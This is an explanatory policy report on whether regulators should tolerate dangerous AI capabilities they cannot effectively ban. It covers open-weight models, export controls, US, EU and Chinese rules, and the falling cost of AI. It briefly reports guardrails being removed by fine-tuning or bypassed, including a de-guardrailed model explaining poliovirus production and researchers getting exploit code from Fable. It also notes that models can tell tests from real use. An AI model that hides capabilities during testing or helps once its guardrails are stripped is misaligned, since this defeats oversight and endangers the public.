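# Whether regulators should tolerate dangerous AI capabilities that they cannot effectively ban

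## What it means to tolerate a dangerous capability

Some artificial intelligence (AI) models can do things that would cause severe harm in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a company's computer network or explaining how to produce a virus. Governments can ban such capabilities, or they can leave some of them legal if they judge that a ban would be unenforceable or do more harm than good. States have faced similar choices over dissenting religions, cannabis and the risks of nuclear power. Unlike in those cases, the dangerous thing in AI is a computer file, which anyone who has it can copy.

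A regulator may judge a capability harmful and have some power to act against it, but be unable to reliably keep it from the people who would misuse it. Should the law forbid the capability anyway, or tolerate it?

### Models, weights and guardrails

The dispute mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers train a model by having computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them can run it. Developers of closed models keep the weights and let others use the models through the developers' own services, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the models.

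Most developers also add guardrails, which make a model refuse harmful requests. Some are filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and others come from training the model to refuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that neither kind holds up well once the weights are public. A user who runs the model on a private machine can leave out the filters and can undo the refusals by fine-tuning, which is a little further training on new examples. People have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. Users also find wordings that get past the guardrails on closed models, but the developers of those models can watch for misuse and repair or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and liable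 to encourage self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that would let a user, or the model itself, cause severe harm. Hacking is one example. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a test in which models had to gain administrative control of a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The testers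 had switched off the guardrails, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

In biology, the usual worry is that a model will help an untrained person develop a weapon. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an open-weight model that no longer had its guardrails how to make poliovirus in a laboratory. The model answered, even though Yoon said the aim was a global pandemic. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, record that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

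Neither example is yet a harm. A real intruder would have to break into the network and then act faster than its defenders. A would-be bioterrorist would need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, as the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, defines "hazard" as a thing's potential to do harm and "risk" as the chance that it will harm someone. A dangerous capability is a hazard in this sense, and its risk depends on who can get access to it and what obstacles they face in using it to do harm.

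Capabilities also come in degrees. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier AISI exercise, a simulated 32-step attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A rule against "hacking ability" therefore has to specify how much ability counts. OpenAI's own safety rules set a threshold called "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction alone.

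### Where the law can act

A legislature can step in at six points between the training of a model and an injury someone causes with it, and "banning a capability" means something different at each.

| Point | What a ban forbids there | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Building a model that has the capability | Developers |
| Release | Publishing the weights, or opening a service to customers | Developers |
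| Hosting | Offering the model for download, or running it on rented computers | Download sites and cloud companies |
| Access | Serving the capability to people who lack approval | Companies that run models for customers |
| Use | Asking a model for help with a forbidden task | Every user |
| Harm | Causing damage with a model's help | Attackers and, where liability extends so far, developers |

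At the training stage, the law could forbid developers to cross a threshold. It could also require them to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which such filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, but also one on gpt-oss in which it did not work. They leave the question open for hacking, because attackers and defenders need such similar knowledge.

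Once an open-weight model is released, rules for its developer can prevent little, because existing copies keep circulating whatever the developer does. Regulators then have to target other companies. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University and wants to ban models that fail a safety review, names download sites such as Hugging Face and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These are chokepoints, places in the supply of AI where regulators can make a few actors comply. Rules on access can be more selective. They could require the developer of a closed model to check who its customers are, and to make its hacking ability available to hospital security teams, for example, while refusing it to everyone else.

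Rules on use and harm apply to people rather than to the model. Stoica (2026), a Berkeley computer scientist who has co-founded several technology companies, argues for such rules in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*. Stoica would make illegal for AI only what is already illegal for humans, with continuous checks on how systems behave in the world.

Lawmakers can also change the point at which a rule applies while they draft it. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would at first have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. The bill had changed from a ban on release to a ban on complicity, and the information itself stayed legal.

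### Tolerance, approval and acceptable risk

Philosophers use "tolerate" more strictly than people do in everyday speech, where it means leaving something alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* divides the concept into three parts. People who tolerate a thing object to it as wrong or bad. They also have a reason to accept it, which outweighs the objection in the circumstances but does not cancel it. And they recognise a limit, beyond which the reasons to reject it are stronger than the reasons to accept it. A regulator might object to a model's hacking ability because criminals could use it to attack hospitals, accept it because defenders need the same ability to find the flaws first, and set the limit at models that can bring down a power grid unaided.

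Cohen (2013), in *Toleration*, adds that leaving something alone counts as toleration only if it is intentional and rests on a principled reason, which excludes laziness and fear. An agency that never opens a case because it lacks the staff has neglected the capability, which is a different failing from tolerating it mistakenly. Cohen also notes that toleration can be genuine and still mistaken. Whether a tolerant policy is right therefore depends on how good the reasons for it are.

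A regulator who does nothing about a capability may also approve of it. An official who sees automated flaw-finding as simply a benefit has no objection to overcome. Or the official may not know what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed in testing. Approval, ignorance and tolerance can look identical from outside, because the capability stays legal in all three cases.

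A harder problem is that toleration may require a power that regulators lack, since the dispute is about capabilities they cannot effectively ban. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "toleration" for what people do voluntarily; someone who has no means of interfering merely "endures". It allows that a powerless group can be tolerant in outlook, if it would hold back even with the power to act. If a ban were impossible at all six points, a regulator would have nothing to decide. But regulators usually have some power over AI. A government cannot recall a model that a foreign company published last year, yet it can forbid cloud companies on its own soil to run it. A regulator tolerates a capability, then, when it judges the capability harmful and could act against it in some way, but leaves it legal or unpunished.

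HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) distinguishes tolerating a risk from finding it acceptably low. People accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it stands, as they do with lightning, which kills about one person in ten million each year. They tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, keep it under review and reduce it further where they can. British regulators therefore ask whether a risk is so great that they must refuse it, or so small that it needs no further precaution. Any risk in between must be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. The 2001 document uses these tests to sort risks into three bands, "unacceptable", "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable", and says that some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits.

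HSE's idea of tolerating a risk only partly fits AI. In HSE's sense, tolerating a nuclear risk requires confidence that somebody is controlling it properly, but the case for tolerating an AI capability usually starts from the observation that control is weak. Anyone who borrows the term from nuclear safety has to say what replaces that control.

### Declared and tacit tolerance

Tolerance can be declared or tacit. It is declared when a legislature or agency writes it into a rule, for instance as an exemption, and tacit when a ban remains law but officials do not enforce it. Dutch cannabis policy has features of both. Selling the drug is still a criminal offence, as in tacit tolerance, but the government publishes the conditions under which prosecutors do not pursue coffee shops. The Government of the Netherlands' *Toleration policy regarding soft drugs and coffee shops* lists them: no nuisance,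 no hard drugs, no advertising, no sales to minors, and no more than five grams per transaction.

The Dutch call this practice *gedogen*. Uitermark (2004), in *The origins and future of the Dutch approach towards drugs*, describes it as organised toleration combined with targeted repression. Its premise is that trying to stamp out all illegality does more harm than good, so officials enforce a rule only where enforcement improves matters overall. Uitermark thinks this worked well for years, but describes how the public turned against it after an explosion destroyed part of the city of Enschede and a fire in a bar killed and maimed dozens of young people. In theory, officials could have prevented both by enforcing existing safety rules. Overlooking harmless offences had become hard to distinguish from failing to enforce rules that mattered, and Prime Minister Wim Kok declared that *gedogen*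 was over.

For AI, the options range from an outright ban to no rule at all. Licensing is the strictest option after a ban, and it means nobody may build or release a model with the capability unless the government has agreed beforehand. Under conditional release, the developer needs no permission but has to meet terms, such as passing tests or giving trusted users access some months before the public. Declared tolerance is looser still. Tacit tolerance has no fixed place on this scale. It is formally a ban, but in practice it may be close to no rule, except that officials can start enforcing the ban at any time. A company that depends on a tacitly tolerated model has no published terms to rely on.

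### The argument for tolerance

Supporters of tolerance often put their case in one breath. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, gives a typical version. Nonproliferation is the policy of keeping a dangerous capability out of most hands indefinitely, and many of its opponents, Toner writes, seem content to say that it "would be draconian and wouldn't even work". Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

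1. Regulators cannot keep the capability from those who would misuse it.
2. A ban that fails to do so still has costs.
3. Those costs exceed the harm that the ban prevents.
4. Better measures against the harm exist.
5. Therefore regulators should tolerate the capability.

Premise 1 rests mainly on the falling cost of building a model with any given level of ability. Premise 2 concerns the lawful users a ban would reach, such as researchers and companies, and the powers that enforcement would give the state. Kapoor and Narayanan expect serious enforcement to require licences for new models, restrictions on open weights and even limits on access to closed models. Premise 3 is a comparison that counts only the harm the ban itself prevents, which excludes any harm attackers could do anyway with other tools.

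Toner supplies the reason for premise 4. Toner agrees that an indefinite ban would be both ineffective and a threat to freedom, but argues that because the capability would still be available, opponents of a ban need another way to deal with it, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or helping the operators of power and water systems rework their security. This argument also has a gap, because a government could take these measures and ban the capability too. Premise 4 counts against a ban only if the ban competes with the better measures for money or political attention, or deprives defenders of tools those measures need.

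"A ban would not work" and "a ban would do greater harm" are separate reasons to tolerate a dangerous capability, though writers on AI policy often give them together. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) write that controlling which systems people develop and how these spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it impedes beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes and disagrees with, combines the two reasons when he predicts that an American ban on open-weight models would stop law-abiding American companies while bad actors abroad kept downloading the models.

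Either ground can hold without the other. A perfectly enforced ban on flaw-finding models might do great harm by preventing defenders from using them, while a ban that nobody obeyed might do hardly any. Weak enforcement also does not settle whether a ban is worth having. Suppose that attacks with some capability would cause $100 million of damage a year, and that a weakly enforced ban would prevent a tenth of it. The ban would be worth having if it cost $3 million a year, but not if it cost $30 million. Enforceability is the degree to which a rule can change the behaviour of its targets at an acceptable cost, so it depends on what the ban costs as well as the share of attacks it prevents.

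The two grounds also justify tolerance for different lengths of time. If the only objection to a ban is that it would not work, the case for tolerance ends once someone finds a practical way to stop a forbidden model from running. But if defenders and researchers need the capability, a ban becomes more harmful as enforcement improves, because more of them lose access.

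## How governments have treated dangerous capabilities so far

In less than two years, the United States government has tried most of the options between a ban and no rule. It wrote a licensing rule for the export of advanced models and abandoned it two days before companies had to comply. It invited developers to submit models for voluntary review, then cut off foreigners' access to two models for 18 days, and later left open-weight models out of the reviews. The European Union and China have relied more on standing requirements, such as testing a model or registering it with an agency. American states have mostly required disclosure.

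### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 15 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. The regulation, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mainly with chips, but it also added a control on the weights of advanced closed models. BIS justified this control on the grounds that such models could help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction, and could support powerful cyber operations and mass surveillance. One of its examples was a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives amateurs protocols and helps them troubleshoot.

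BIS used the amount of computation that went into training as a stand-in for these abilities and set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. A company with a closed model above that threshold would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad.

A developer who published a model's weights needed no licence, however capable the model was, because American export controls do not apply to software and technology that are already public. BIS reasoned that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The exemption also loosened the control on closed models. As National Law Review explains, the control did not cover any model whose training took fewer operations than that of the most advanced published one. If a company had published a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a competitor's closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ would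 have dropped out of the control, although it was at twice the original threshold. A developer who trained an open-weight model further could still come under the rule if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of what the most advanced open-weight model had taken, whichever was higher.

BIS placed a condition on closed models but explicitly tolerated open-weight ones. The exemption has the three parts that philosophers look for in toleration. BIS objected to what the models might do, gave a reason to accept publication anyway, and limited that judgement to the present.

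The AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but no company ever had to comply with them. On 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), now under President Trump, announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler had told officials not to enforce the rule. BIS now argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier.

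The press release did not repeal the rule, however. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had taken none of the steps that a repeal requires, so the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect. Commerce told GAO that it had only informed the public how it meant to use its discretion. GAO concluded instead that an instruction never to enforce a rule against anyone suspends the rule, and that Commerce should have submitted that decision to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advises exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case.

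As of that decision in May 2026, closed weights above the threshold still legally required an export licence, but officials had orders not to enforce the requirement. This is tacit tolerance, although it was publicly announced, and it could equally be called an incomplete repeal. It doesn't fit the stricter concept well, because Kessler objected to the rule and said little about what the models could do.

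### From a voluntary review to a worldwide shutdown

The administration took up dangerous capabilities again in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invites developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a previous draft allowed 90 days, and that an early version would have made the review compulsory. The National Security Agency and two other agencies are to build a classified benchmark to determine which models qualify.

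Section 3 of the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the benchmark nonetheless provides what a compulsory system would need, a way to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. But the order as written was a form of declared tolerance, because a developer could refuse the requested review and still release the model legally.

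Ten days later Commerce turned to its export-control powers instead. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong guardrails against hacking and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer guardrails, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users'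 nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. The restriction on foreign nationals became, in effect, a ban on offering the models at all, even to Americans, who were legally free to use them.

A report by researchers at Amazon prompted the order. They had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its guardrails, and in one case to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models, found that they could do the same, and argued that a general standard of recalling models over such a narrow gap would halt new releases across the industry. The administration objected to the company's conduct. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed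 Anthropic's unwillingness to address the government's concerns. Anthropic's account is much more detailed than the administration's, but Anthropic is the company under the order. It says the letter gave no specifics, so outsiders cannot tell how dangerous officials thought the capability was.

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) points out that the directive was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model itself. The Diffusion Rule would have done so earlier, but it was never enforced. The directive covered only one company's models. The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and marketed it with a promise of access across borders.

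Commerce relaxed the ban in two steps. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that their joint efforts had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests than before. It had also promised the government early access to future models, prompt notice of serious ways round the guardrails, and staff and computing power for joint research. DW reports that Lutnick's letter linked the lifting of controls to commitments of this sort.

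A ban had become a set of conditions that Anthropic had negotiated for itself. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department, particularly about access by foreigners. In the same month, a government request was enough to get OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers.

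### The exemption for open-weight models

On 4 August, White House officials met the leading American AI companies to go over the review framework that the June order called for. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders know its scope only from anonymous accounts given to reporters, which at first seem to differ.

The White House's plan for vetting AI models would exempt open-weight models from any country, including American ones. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cite three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models at all. CNN's *Open vs. closed* reports that the framework covers only the most powerful closed models and excludes open ones, including Chinese models, "at least for now". The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests,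 sources say*, a Bloomberg story, leads with the exemption for Chinese models, the part that mattered most to companies competing with China. It reports that officials had told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be tested, but it also refers in places to an exemption for open-weight models in general.

None of the three reports contains an official reason, and the White House did not answer CNN's request for comment. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, came closest to giving one at a security conference in Las Vegas. He said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that a regulatory regime would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. This may explain why the framework is light and why American open models were spared, but it doesn't explain why Chinese ones were spared too.

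Only two weeks earlier, officials had been threatening the Chinese developers, as the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren describes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of covertly using American models' outputs to train its own, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Uren expected Washington to act, but administration officials told CNN in August that no ban on Chinese models was planned. The administration may have left these models out of a voluntary review because a company in Beijing has little reason to give an unreleased model to the National Security Agency, though nobody has said so on the record.

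The review is formally voluntary, so the exemption only frees open-weight developers from an invitation. How much that matters in practice depends on how freely closed developers can decline, and after what happened to Anthropic in June, they might well hesitate to. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. If so, closed models face a condition, while open-weight models have an unusual form of declared tolerance, which officials announced privately to companies and never published. Critics of the exemption include MacCarthy, who wants the same review for both kinds of model, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release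 Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so the public cannot check whether the exemption still has the same terms.

In September Trump, who has encouraged the AI industry to police itself, signed an accord on AI regulation with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It leaves room for later regulation, but it forbids no capability and consists largely of measures that companies take on themselves, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

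### Proposals to let the government block a model

Export law gave Commerce power over foreigners' access. Two proposals in Congress would let the government stop a release to Americans as well.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would require developers of frontier models to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an "emergency order" suspending or restricting a model's development, release or use inside the company, but only after finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

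The Senate version is vaguer, because its negotiators had published no text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on it in September. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests. "Unsafe" could be a much lower bar than "imminent catastrophic risk", depending on how the bill defines it.

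Other members of Congress have gone further, for example with a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for a different mechanism, an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems. Developers of closed models can do that by turning off their services, but open-weight developers cannot, so the act might work as a ban on publishing weights if it covered them.

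The November 2026 elections changed who will decide on these bills. Democrats won majorities in both houses, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, whereas the Senate draft would override state AI laws more broadly. On 4 December, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could pass. Trump, who remains president, has resisted measures that might hold the industry back.

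### State laws on disclosure

While Congress has debated, states have passed milder laws that rely mainly on disclosure and incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish the safety framework they follow and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employee whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

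Illinois has gone beyond disclosure with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

These are all conditions, and a developer that meets them may release a model whatever it can do. New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer's own finding of such a risk would have triggered the ban. The legislature removed that clause when it amended the act, at Governor Kathy Hochul's insistence, to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act instead requires the developer to tell the public and the state how it deals with risk.

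### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for all general-purpose models and a heavier set for models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough that their failures could harm people across the Union. The act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, test the models by trying to make them misbehave (adversarial testing), and report serious incidents. The European Commission has had power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

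The act treats open-weight models in almost the opposite way to the Diffusion Rule. It exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence from some of its technical documentation requirements, but not if the model has systemic risk. A powerful open-weight model is therefore subject to the same testing and reporting requirements as a closed one.

Article 93 of the act backs these conditions by allowing the Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This could end a closed model's service in Europe, but for an open-weight model it would end only the developer's own distribution. Apart from this reserve power, the EU has mostly avoided banning what models can do, although since December 2026 it has forbidden "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.

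Graylin and Rosenwasser write that every public-facing AI service in China has to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch, and that developers had completed the filing for more than 700 models by the end of 2025. They present this as evidence that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. The assessments also enforce China's controls on content, so the number of filings is weak evidence of how closely officials look at hacking or biological weapons.

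China has so far let its companies publish model weights that anyone abroad can use. In July 2026 Uren cited emerging reports that Beijing was considering restricting exports of AI technology, including open-weight models. Publishing weights has served Chinese interests. A director at Z.ai said in 2025 that the company had to be open for people to use its models, and the government has promoted AI as a public good for all humankind. But Uren argues that more capable models are more dangerous, that users can quickly remove their guardrails, and that the Chinese government is unlikely to stay comfortable with that for long.

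This is a forecast based on reports of a discussion, and the reports describe no decision. Chinese companies were still publishing strong models in the autumn. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka judged China's Kimi K3.1 Pro to be the best model with downloadable weights as of 3 December. Much like Commerce's directive, a restriction on foreign access would be a ban at the release stage aimed at users outside the country.

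### Where the strict rules fall

The difference in treatment is clearest when the rules for closed and open-weight models stand side by side.

| Measure | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| US Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Condition: an export licence above 10²⁶ operations; tacit tolerance since May 2025 | Declared tolerance |
| US directive of 12 June 2026 | Ban on foreigners' access to two models, replaced by negotiated conditions | Not covered |
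| US review framework, August 2026 | Voluntary review, which critics regard as a condition in practice | Declared tolerance, in an unpublished document |
| State laws | Condition: disclosure, and audits in Illinois | The same duties for large developers |
| EU AI Act | Condition, with a power to order withdrawal | The same duties if the model has systemic risk |
| China | Condition: assessment and filing before a public launch | The same for public services; limits on foreign access reportedly under discussion |

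In the United States, the strictest measures have applied to a few domestic companies that run closed models. These companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose, and because they keep their weights private, an order can take effect the day it arrives. A similar order to Z.ai about GLM-5.2 would have achieved little, since the company is in China and its users already had the weights.

The August framework exempts American companies that publish their models' weights, even though they are as easy to find as Anthropic and the government could stop them just as quickly before publication. Ease of enforcement therefore does not fully explain which companies the framework covers. The exemption is more consistent with Cairncross's remarks about supporting American open-source AI.

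When the US government can't regulate a developer directly, it has restricted the developer's suppliers. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries' data centres, as Lau and colleagues report. A week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, its export blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. These measures restrict what Chinese companies can train in future but don't affect the models they have already published.

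The Chinese government, by contrast, can reach the developers who publish the strongest open-weight models, and it already requires them to file with it before they launch a service in China.

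## Why a ban on a fixed capability loses force

The argument for tolerance assumes that regulators cannot keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that governments no longer believe they can limit powerful hacking models to benign users, and agreed with them. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released that month, was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models. GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out. How far the assumption holds depends on which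 capability a ban covers and how long the ban has to last.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed capability. A frontier policy applies to whatever the most advanced systems are at the time. For example, a government that wanted to know how fast AI was progressing could require reports on each year's largest training runs. A fixed-capability policy applies to any model that reaches a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid, however small or old the model is.

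Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, so a regulator has only a few companies to watch. But once someone has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

Toner compares this with a world in which advances in nuclear technology keep reducing how much uranium a small bomb needs and how enriched it must be. At first, inspectors in that world could control the bomb by tracking large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become both more invasive and less effective. Real nuclear technology has not developed this way, which is one reason controls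 on it have remained workable. AI is harder to control than the bombs in this comparison in one respect, because each bomb needs its own uranium, while one published set of weights can supply any number of users.

Toner was answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose to keep misusable AI from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, locking down weights and adding safeguards to models. Toner does not reject these tools altogether. Export controls on chips might well limit how many players can build a cluster of several hundred thousand graphics processors, though they cannot stop someone from stacking eight in a basement. Toner's argument covers only misuse by people, not the risk that AI systems themselves escape human control.

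### How fast the cost falls

The best measurements are of the cost of running a model. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science at an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for 0.04 cents a question.

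At the average rate, a task that costs $1,000 to run today would cost about $77 after one year, $6 after two and 46 cents after three. An attacker who can afford one attempt today could make about 2,200 attempts for the same money in three years.

The rate of decline varied around this average. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics. They fell fastest, 75-fold a year, just after a model first reached a given score, and the decline slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even if costs fell only 4.7-fold a year from the beginning, the $1,000 task would cost less than $10 after three years.

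None of the five benchmarks tests hacking or biology. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, offers a more direct comparison for hacking. On short hacking tasks, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. Tasks that both models solved every time cost an average of $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. However, V4-Pro did much worse in a long simulated attack, so the saving applies only to easier tasks.

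Some of the fall in prices comes from competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes this to competition, cheaper hardware and better algorithms, which need less computation for the same result. Better algorithms alone account for roughly a 3-fold fall. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine doesn't benefit when sellers cut their margins, so their costs probably fall more slowly than 13-fold a year.

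All these figures are for the cost of running a model, not training one. The cost of training determines how many developers could build the capability themselves, but an attacker who uses a published model does not have to pay it, because the developer already has.

### How the capability reaches attackers

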